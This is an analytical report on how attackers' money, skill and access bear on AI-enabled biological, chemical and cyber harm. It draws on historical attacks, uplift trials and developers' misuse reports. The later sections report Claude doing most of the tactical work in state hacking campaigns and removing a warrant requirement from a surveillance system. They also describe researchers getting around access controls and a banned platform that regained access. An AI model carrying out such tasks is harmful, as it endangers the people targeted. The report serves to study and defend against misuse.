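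| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | One, according to the FBI | No reliable figure, probably small | A government biodefence laboratory, according to the FBI | Weeks of attacks, after a long scientific career | 5 |
| September 2001 attacks | 19 hijackers, plus organisers abroad | About $720,000 to $900,000 | Flight schools, al-Qaeda's camps and other people's aircraft | Nearly two years | Almost 3,000 |

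Four cases are too few for a statistical comparison, but among them deaths did not rise with spending. Aum spent more than 70 times as much as the September 2001 plotters but killed less than 1% as many people. The Soviet programme was by far the largest of the four, and its known victims lived near one of its own facilities.

Death tolls are a poor measure of what an attacker could have done. The Soviet programme produced weapons that the government could have used in a war, but there is no confirmed case of it doing so. A planner who looked only at deaths would rank the programme below the Madrid bombers. How a state with these resources might use AI depends on its decisions as well as its laboratories, and past restraint is weak evidence of how a later government would behave in a crisis.

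### Why Aum's money bought so little

Aum Shinrikyo had almost everything that supporters of a wider scope worry about. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the cult's net worth grew from about $4.3 million in 1989 to more than $1 billion by 1995, and it recruited scientists in Japan and Russia specifically to develop weapons. Most of the officials and experts that the subcommittee's staff interviewed put Aum's worldwide membership between 40,000 and 60,000.

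How much of this wealth Aum spent on weapons is less certain. Zhang attributes the $69 million figure to Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied Aum's nuclear and chemical efforts. Prices have slightly more than doubled since the mid-1990s, so this would have been a little over $30 million at the time. The consultancy Stratfor puts spending on all of Aum's unconventional weapons at "tens of millions of dollars", which is consistent with that figure. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* mentions only "millions". Zhang warns that the evidence for the top band is sparse.

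Aum's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people, and its earlier sarin attack in Matsumoto killed at least seven. The Tokyo attack injured many more, dozens of them severely, so it probably would have crossed California's threshold too. The cult's biological programme failed completely. Aum released material around Tokyo several times between 1990 and 1995, but no one appears to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves.

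Bleek thinks any one of several problems would have been enough to cause this failure. The head of the programme had done doctoral work in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. If Aum had overcome its first obstacle, it would probably have failed at the next, and its methods of spreading the material were crude. The cult also avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material, presumably because investigators could have traced an order, and so it turned to worse sources.

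Much of Aum's trouble came from how it made decisions. Nehorayoff and colleagues blame unchecked fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Better technical advice would not have helped, because Aum ignored its own test results. It released one of its biological products even after tests on mice showed no ill effects.

The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* treats Aum as proof that weapons of mass destruction are within reach of groups without a state. Stratfor emphasises that guns and explosives remain cheaper and more effective for killing many people. Both can be right, because Aum made a chemical weapon but killed fewer people with it than the London bombers killed for about $14,000.

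Aum Shinrikyo's chemists did much better than its biologists. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study based on interviews with Aum members, explained why in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". If he is right, written advice from an AI model would help an attacker more with chemical weapons than with biological ones, although biological weapons could kill far more people.

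### Skill that instructions leave out

Danzig's "hands-on feel" is an example of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not convey. A recipe can tell a baker to knead dough until it is smooth, but the baker learns what smooth dough feels like by making bread. Laboratory workers similarly learn from practice and from their colleagues.

Zhang divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, following the sociologist Harry Collins. "Weak" knowledge is what experts could write down but have never bothered to. "Somatic" knowledge is physical, like keeping one's balance on a bicycle. "Communal" knowledge comes from belonging to a group that does the work. An AI model could most easily help with the weak kind, since it can learn whatever experts do write down. It can describe a physical technique, but the user still has to practise. A lone attacker would also lack experienced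 colleagues, though a good model might partly fill their role.

The best-known argument that tacit knowledge is a barrier to bioweapons comes from Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), in *Barriers to bioweapons*. According to her publisher's summary, bioweapons programmes rarely achieve the expected results, "whatever the magnitude of investment". She drew her argument from the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and from Aum, according to *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), a review by the physician Amesh Adalja. Adalja admits that he never had a satisfying answer when audiences asked why nobody had carried out a large biological attack if the process was so easy, and her book gave him a better one.

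In an article with the same main title, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that, as well as skill, a programme depends on how its managers organise the work and whether its scientists can learn from one another. Secrecy makes such learning harder, because people who may not discuss their work cannot pass on what they have learned. She finds the same obstacles in small programmes as in large ones. Her chapter on the Soviet programme is subtitled "failed integration", and the one on the American programme pairs "scientific progress" with "operational failure".

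Her evidence counts against any threat model that treats money as a substitute for competence. It gives less support for ignoring well-funded programmes, because a programme can disappoint its own government and still be extremely dangerous. In 1979, an accidental release from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, more than all of Aum's attacks together. The five programmes are also decades old, and their scientists had none of today's laboratory services or software.

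Conventional weapons require some skill too. Oftedal describes a British cell that spent around $15,000 on attacks in London and Glasgow in 2007. The two attackers, a junior doctor and an engineer, had steady incomes, scientific educations and enough money for five cars, but their bombs failed to explode and the only person who died was one of the two.

### The anthrax letters and access through a job

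In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In 2010 the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had acted alone. He had died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax had come from.

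If the FBI was right, the attacker did not face the problems that defeated Aum. His employer had already supplied the laboratory, the material and many years of practice, all for legitimate research, so he needed little money of his own. He also had no team to manage and no purchases to hide.

The death toll may understate what such a person could do. Some of the letters told recipients to take medicine, so the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible. Estimates of clean-up costs range from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than $1 billion, and the highest of these would exceed California's damage threshold.

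This case is the closest to Zhang's hypothetical microbiologist, though the real suspect had much more experience. The letters show that institutional access combined with deep expertise can substitute for large sums of money, but not that a graduate student with the same access could have carried out the attack, or how much an AI model would have made up for the student's lesser expertise.

### What money can buy now

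Aum had to build its own facilities, but an attacker today could rent shared commercial laboratory space, which Zhang prices at between $1,000 and $50,000, the second-lowest band. The space comes with equipment, but the attacker would still need the skill to use it.

Contract laboratories, which run experiments for paying clients, widen what an attacker can buy, because they sell their staff's tacit knowledge as well as the use of their equipment. But the staff can ask what an order is for and refuse it, so whether an attacker can buy the service depends on the seller's checks as much as on the price.

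Checks on synthetic DNA are the most developed example. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and verify the customer. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that do this. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, the United States had no law requiring every supplier to screen orders, and the European Commission had only proposed binding rules for the EU, in December 2025.

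A condition attached to federal funding does not bind a buyer who uses private money, so two people with the same budget can have different access depending on where they live and who pays for their work.

Computing has become easier to get than laboratory work. Buying a single high-end Nvidia processor costs about $40,000, according to Zhang, which would use up most of the second band. Renting one for a few days costs far less and requires no building or technician. Using somebody else's model is cheaper still. In April 2026, Moonshot AI charged $3 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output from its Kimi K2.5 model. If each attempt at a difficult task used two million tokens, 100 attempts would cost $600. That fits within Zhang's lowest band, so a tester has little reason to assume that an attacker with little money would stop after five attempts.

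Britain's AI Security Institute found that models succeed at more hacking tasks when they can use more tokens, so the number of attempts matters. Zhang concludes that earlier tests with small budgets underestimated what attackers could do. As prices fall, the same $1,000 buys more attempts and often a better model. This helps cyberattackers at nearly every step, since most of their work happens on a computer. A biological attacker gets cheaper advice but still has to do the laboratory work.

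Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that technology removes the skill barrier at all. According to a 2024 podcast summary from George Mason University, she thinks new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve. This was a reasonable reading of the programmes she studied, but it fits contract services less well, because the people who run the tools there already have the expertise. Researchers can test directly in trials whether AI can replace some of that skill.

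### What the record can show about attackers with AI

The historical record is strongest for cheap, conventional attacks. It shows that a few people with a few thousand dollars can kill dozens, and that a patient organisation with half a million dollars once killed thousands. None of these attackers had useful AI, so the figures are a baseline for measuring how much AI would help an attacker.

Bleek knew of only two attempts by non-state attackers to make and spread biological weapons of the kind Aum wanted: Aum's own and the 2001 letters. Only the letters killed people. Aum's failure is weak evidence about a similar group's chance of success, because a single failure is compatible with both an even chance and a one-in-a-thousand chance.

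No attacker, including any state, has deliberately killed millions of people with a modern biological weapon, and no low-resource attacker is known to have come close. Supporters of the narrow and wider scopes therefore both lack a precedent that shows which resources would be enough for an attack on the scale of COVID-19.

The record is more useful for identifying the obstacles AI would have to remove. Aum lacked practical skill, and AI might have helped it detect and correct some of its mistakes, though probably not its habit of ignoring failed tests. Bleek cautions that Aum failed largely through bungling and that a later group might be less inept. A group with Aum's money and better judgement would probably gain more from AI than Aum would have, but there is no past case from which to estimate how much more.

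## Whether AI helps novices or experts more

Researchers can test whether AI helps novices or experts more by giving a model to people with different amounts of training and comparing what they manage to do with it. If the model mostly helps novices, a developer that stops novices from misusing it removes most of the danger it adds, and the narrow scope looks sensible. If it mostly helps trained people, much of the added danger comes from attackers who already have staff and laboratories, and the narrow scope leaves them out.

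Whether AI helps novices or experts more depends partly on how researchers measure help. Suppose reviewers grade attack plans out of 100, and only plans that score at least 80 would work. A model that raises a novice's plan from 10 to 50 and an expert's from 70 to 85 adds far more points to the novice's plan, but only the expert's plan would work. A later model might raise the novice's plan past 80 and add almost nothing to the expert's.

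### More skill or more scale

AI can give attackers skills they lack or let them do more of what they already know how to do. *Threat Models* (2024), by the AI security company Irregular, is a matrix of cyber threats that pairs these two kinds of help with five levels of human expertise.

| Attacker | What more skill could allow | What more scale could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical person | Causing harm after getting access to a system | Discovering that hacking is an option |
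| Technical non-expert | Running a whole attack from start to finish | Discovering that hacking is an option |
| Niche expert, such as a cybercrime group | Attacking well-defended targets | Sending many more tailored scam messages |
| Cybersecurity expert | Running a long, covert intrusion | Finding and ranking targets |
| State-level attacker | Inventing new kinds of attack | Running far more covert intrusions |

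Irregular's matrix describes possibilities without estimating their size, but its distinction between skill and scale is useful in biology too. A model adds skill when it teaches a history student a laboratory technique, and scale when it lets a virologist review 500 papers in an afternoon. A trial that recruits only novices mostly measures skill, so it could miss much of what a model would do for a weapons programme.

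### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on novices doing physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025 they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

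The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Only 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

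Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, AI could plausibly have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would have been.

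The main result is evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but does not show that the benefit was zero. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey had predicted 12% and 27%. They overestimated what novices could do, which is a reason to be cautious about threat models that rely on expert guesses.

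The trial was easier than an attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and would have better models. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people using that model in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only about two months earlier. Fewer errors in a written protocol may not mean more success in the laboratory, but a null result from mid-2025 is a poor basis for ruling out help from late-2026 models.

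### Why written tests show larger gains

Novices gained much more from AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. (Its lead author is not the Zhang who wrote the taxonomy of attackers.) The participants were 10 people without a scientific or technical background, who answered many written questions, and 47 people with such a background, most of whom did a single programming task each. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

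AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, meaning that the number of right answers per wrong answer rose by that factor.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. AI can therefore help a novice outscore an expert who works without it, but these results don't show whether novices or experts gain more from AI, because none of the experts used it.

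A novice can do well on a written test by copying the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this. The AI group's answers often seemed to contain model-written text, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On several tests, the best model alone scored higher than novices with AI. On one set of biology questions, the model got 60.5% and the novices got 42.2%, so the novices' own judgement seems to have lowered their scores.

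Laboratory work requires someone to handle the material and notice when it looks wrong, so copying an AI's answers does not work. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that text only describes. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. On a DNA assembly task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first orders sooner, but its orders were correct about as often as the other group's.

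The laboratory results also complicate the argument that tacit knowledge keeps novices out. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, which the researchers had not expected. Some practical skills may be easier to learn alone than accounts of past weapons programmes suggest, although very few participants completed the harder tasks that followed.

Even on written tasks, the AI group doesn't always score higher. In one virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. The AI group scored 53.4% and the others scored 58.2%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers suspect that AI helps less once someone has found the right document. This result is less reliable than the rest because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

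### Planning an attack on paper

Planning an attack requires more than answering separate questions correctly, but less than laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most participants had taken at least one relevant university-level course, but none had completed a degree in the field.

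The trial specified the attacker's resources more precisely than most company policies do. In three of the four fields, participants played a lone extremist with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, they played a smuggler with $75,000. Some participants planned with an unreleased AI model, some with an ordinary search engine, and others with the search engine on the first day before revising their work with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

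Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if AI improved at least one measure by 10% or more of its scale, the improvement was statistically significant, and it appeared in both new and revised plans. Only radiological plans met this standard. Biological plans showed the least improvement.

The model often taught well without making the plans much better. In 69% of chemical cases and 19% of biological ones, expert graders judged its instruction at least as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, yet neither field showed material uplift over a search engine. An earlier RAND trial with 15 teams and models from summer 2023 also found no significant difference. Good instruction adds little if people can already find most of it online, or if they don't know how to build a plan around it.

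The standard was strict, so AI may still have helped somewhat where the finding was "no material uplift." Some aspects of the chemical plans did improve when participants revised them with AI. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades reflect what experts thought would work. Amazon later trained the model to handle radiological requests more safely and updated its filters. Amazon reports that the model then no longer met the standard for uplift.

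Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded people with more training, so their trial, like the other two, can show how much novices gain from AI but not whether experts gain more. Hong and colleagues suspect that experts do gain more, because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a similar case about people with basic university training in biology, and adds that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

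### What expert testers found

Most of the evidence on experts comes from AI companies' own tests. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported an uplift trial, which compares people with and without the model. Each group in that trial had just 8 to 10 people. Anthropic has since tested its models more widely. According to its system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and safeguards), its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 included two biology uplift trials, red teaming by experts, who probe the model for dangerous help, and further red teaming with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

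In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model's performance on scientific tasks in chemistry rose with the user's expertise and skill at prompting. People without specialist expertise also did significantly better with the model than with the internet alone. All ten participants in one trial had doctorates in chemistry; seven used the model and three did not. Anthropic appears to count these chemists as non-experts, presumably because they did not specialise in weapons. Amazon's non-experts had not completed a degree in the field they were tested on, so the two companies' findings about "non-experts" concern people with very different training.

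In another test, five teams of three planned biological attacks with the model. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations specialist and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but the least in acquiring and producing the material, where physical barriers matter most. Every plan still had critical gaps.

Anthropic also ran an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI expert for 16 hours on a plan. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

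Anthropic considers this its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 can substitute for rare expertise. With only six teams, though, luck could easily explain the ranking. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. No team worked without AI, so the time saved is the graders' estimate.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the results of a second exercise, with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams. The specialists scored slightly higher than the generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell their work apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The two exercises suggest that AI can bring a trained biologist close to a specialist's level, at least in written planning. Neither exercise shows how much AI helps people with no training, because every team included a biologist with a doctorate.

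Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for weapons work rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning it saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. With so few testers, one person's opinion or skill at using AI could change the results considerably. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, the score for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's.

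The testers also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. Some of these mistakes were quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. This may be the clearest reason to expect experts to gain more than novices for now, though their advantage would shrink as models became more reliable.

### Helping experts without crossing the threshold

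Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which applies to people with basic technical backgrounds, although it finds this hard to establish with confidence. It decided that the model had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

In the same card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. This is consistent with its decision, because the higher threshold depends on whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 can't replace most of them. The model rarely came up with new ideas, and it sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. A team with good scientists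 can supply the ideas and judgement itself and use the model for the rest of the work.

In Irregular's terms, the higher threshold measures added skill but mostly does not measure added scale, such as faster work by a state programme that already has top specialists. To cover such programmes, a developer would need a second test, based on how much time a model saves a competent team or how much it raises that team's chance of success.

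Anthropic's safeguards went further than its threshold required and reflected a threat model that already included skilled attackers. It sold the general public a restricted version of Mythos 5, Fable 5, and planned to give vetted users access to the full model's biological abilities. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and says it thinks advanced AI could accelerate them.

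Anthropic wrote the thresholds, chose the tests and made the final decisions itself, and it has a commercial interest in being able to release its models. Its account is more credible because it hired outside testers for some of the work and published results that reflect badly on its models' safety. But much of its conclusion depends on how it interpreted a few people's opinions. MCNAIR points out in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* that most of Anthropic's case rests on weaknesses that human testers saw in the model's judgement, ideas and technical advice. Another company could read the same test results and decide that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs from its Mythos 5 tests would work.

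### A trial that would compare them

To find out who gains more, researchers would need to give the same tasks to people at several levels of skill and randomly assign half of each level to use AI. The levels might be first-year students, science graduates, biologists with doctorates and specialists in the field being tested. The researchers would then compare the gain at each level:

gain from AI = average result with AI − average result without AI.

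A trial comparing how much AI helps people at two levels of expertise would have to be large. If results vary equally in every group, it would need about four times as many people as a trial measuring the gain at one level with the same precision. Hong and colleagues would have needed about 600 participants instead of 153, and hundreds of specialists would be much harder to recruit than students.

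A study comparing how much AI helps novices and experts would need tasks with a wide range of difficulty. Experts who score 95% on an easy task without AI can gain at most five points from it, while novices who fail a very hard task with or without AI appear to gain nothing. Some tasks should involve harmless laboratory work, since results on written tasks have been a poor guide to results in the lab. Researchers should also measure how long each task takes, because a specialist who finishes in half the time has gained a lot even if the quality of the work is unchanged.

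Threat models should vary an attacker's skill with AI separately from their skill in biology. Zhang's taxonomy of attackers grades the two separately, but Anthropic's planning exercises paired every biologist with an AI expert. The exercises may therefore overstate how much the model would help a biologist working alone. The pairing is realistic for a wealthy group that could hire an AI expert.

Researchers are unlikely to recruit a foreign state's weapons scientists for a trial. Governments could instead test how much AI helps their own cleared specialists and share the result with developers without revealing the tasks. Otherwise, developers would have to extrapolate from civilian experts, who may work very differently from a large, secret organisation.

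The models would also have to be current when the results came out. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Researchers could shorten the delay by preparing the tasks and grading rules in advance and recruiting new participants whenever a much better model appeared. If they kept the tasks the same, they could also see whether novices were catching up with experts from one model to the next.

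## Who misuses AI now, and whether developers can stop the strongest attackers

The best evidence on who is already using AI models to cause harm comes from AI developers, which investigate misuse of their own services and publish some of the cases. Trials show only what volunteers can do with a model.

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored hackers, criminals, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. Anthropic sorts the cases into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, in which a company covertly trains its own model on another model's answers.

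| Who, on Anthropic's assessment | What they used Claude for | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian spies, consistent with the group known as Midnight Blizzard | Nearly every step of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian | Stolen email, drone software and over 300,000 national identity records |
| A French-speaking activist working alone | Breaking into the websites of European political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 stolen records, including people's political opinions |
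| Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates | Finding unknown flaws in security products and targeting about 50 organisations | Stolen student data and citizens' records |
| A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service | Building a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The service runs the system on local computers |
| An engineering cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | One test firing, which appears to have failed |
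| Working scientists, most with links to state institutions | Planning and writing up research on dangerous viruses and toxins | Research plans, analysis and computer designs, but no known weapon |

The Russian group and the French-speaking activist had very different resources, but both had AI agents do much of the work. The Russian group's agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. The activist's agents searched for weaknesses and checked the findings of different AI models. The activist also exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, to break into at least four sites.

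A campaign on this scale used to suggest that a state was behind it, because few others could employ enough skilled people. Anthropic concludes that sophistication is no longer "a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It separately analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate AI, rather than in technical skill. A threat model that grades attackers only by their hacking experience would therefore underestimate some of them.

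The Chinese-speaking hackers don't fit neatly into the usual categories. One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group also collected foreign military publications that matched a state's intelligence priorities. Anthropic calls this espionage but does not name a government agency behind it.

### From a state operation to a lone activist

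Anthropic detected its best-known case of state misuse of AI in mid-September 2025, by a group it labelled GTG-1002 and identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

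People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target, finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it. A human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The group relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, so Claude mainly saved it labour. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations.

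The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude made mistakes that the operators had to catch. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

In November 2025 Anthropic warned that groups with less experience and money might be able to carry out attacks like this. By September 2026 it had found the same way of working among every class of cyberattacker it investigated, and anyone could download software that provided much of the framework needed. The French-speaking activist's campaign came in spring 2026, six to eight months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002. A developer that assumed only states could carry out such attacks would have had an outdated threat model within a year.

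### What OpenAI and Google have found

Other developers have also found state actors among their users. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers using AI in late 2025 to research targets, deceive people and develop malware more productively. In May 2026 the group described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use.

OpenAI has reported many cases of covert propaganda. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts, probably from China, that used invented personas to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. In October OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The think tank's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. OpenAI gave the operation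 the second-highest rating on an impact scale, partly because politicians in several countries had probably responded to it publicly.

The operators' reports were less reliable. OpenAI could not corroborate everything the operators claimed to have done, and they had asked its models to find incidents they could take credit for. Investigators who read an attacker's chatbot conversations may therefore learn what the attacker told an employer rather than what happened.

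OpenAI and Anthropic have given different impressions of how much AI helps attackers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reported OpenAI's view that most attackers were using AI to speed up old methods, without gaining new offensive abilities. Anthropic's 2026 report puts more weight on individuals who can now do the work of a team. Both descriptions could be accurate, because AI may give a person the ability to carry out old methods they could never have carried out alone.

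### What developers cannot see

A developer can report only the misuse of its own models that its investigators notice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used several companies' models for different parts of an operation. In such cases, each company may see only part of the operation. A developer sees nothing of an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

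Anthropic also warns that it chose notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse. The cases therefore don't show what share of attackers work for states. States may be overrepresented because their operations are more interesting to investigate and publish, or underrepresented because their staff are better at avoiding detection. The 832 banned accounts are a broader sample, but this sample also includes only people Anthropic caught.

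Outsiders can check little of this evidence. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published its own report on one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026, which gives that case some independent support, but most of the other cases have none. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it accuses of distillation, and it benefits if customers believe it catches misuse.

Press accounts of the biological cases have gone further than the evidence. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) described attempts to use Claude to develop biological weapons, but Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Their research could have contributed to weapons, but also to vaccines or painkillers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) emphasises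 this ambiguity, yet treats Anthropic's report as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. That conclusion is well supported for hacking and fraud, but for biology it depends on the scientists' motives, which nobody outside the laboratories knows.

### Why a limit by actor fails for cyberattacks

States and criminals use the same commercial models for hacking, so a developer could leave states out of its threat model only if it knew who was behind each account. Anthropic took ten days to map the full extent of the GTG-1002 operation, and in other cases its investigation did not settle who was responsible. For example, it judged that a Russia-based team building an attack drone swarm were freelancers, but it could not verify the team's claim to have money from the Russian Ministry of Defence.

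The published cases offer much less guidance on the largest harms, because none of them is a mass-casualty attack. GTG-1002 sought information, and the cell in Yemen had not produced a working weapon, as far as Anthropic knows. Anthropic thinks its biological cases show that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely get around its access controls to use Claude for work with both peaceful and military applications. It does not consider these cases evidence of an imminent threat that Claude has made worse.

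The argument for including state weapons programmes still depends mainly on their laboratories and staff, because those cases don't establish that such a programme has gained much from AI. All five cases concern working scientists, so they provide no example of a dangerous novice. Novices may be missing because filters stopped them early or because Anthropic did not consider their attempts notable.

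In two of the five cases, the narrow scope of Anthropic's biological filter let researchers in state-supported programmes use Claude to study and redesign toxins largely without interference. The filter worked as intended, but Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe, and these researchers were specialists working on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably detect a specialist's intentions and that the most advanced biological abilities can safely be offered only to trusted users.

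The surveillance cases are real examples of political harm that casualty thresholds don't count. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a warrant requirement from the part of the Malian system that compiles intelligence files on phone users. Anthropic also banned 16 accounts that it linked to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies, one of which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year.

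### Banning accounts and checking identities

Developers most often respond to misuse by banning accounts. This is quick and easy, but determined users come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The operator regained access within days and later changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

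A ban also cannot undo completed work. Mali's surveillance system runs on a local model, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it. The cell in Yemen had already used Claude to help build its guidance software and had a simulation toolkit that worked offline.

Bans are more useful when the developer also shares what it learned. Anthropic sent its findings on the virology platform to government authorities and other AI companies, and those companies could then look for the same people among their own users. Governments and international bodies often have no other way to learn of this activity. For example, one of the toxin researchers disguised the identity of the agents in official progress reports but revealed it to Claude while writing them.

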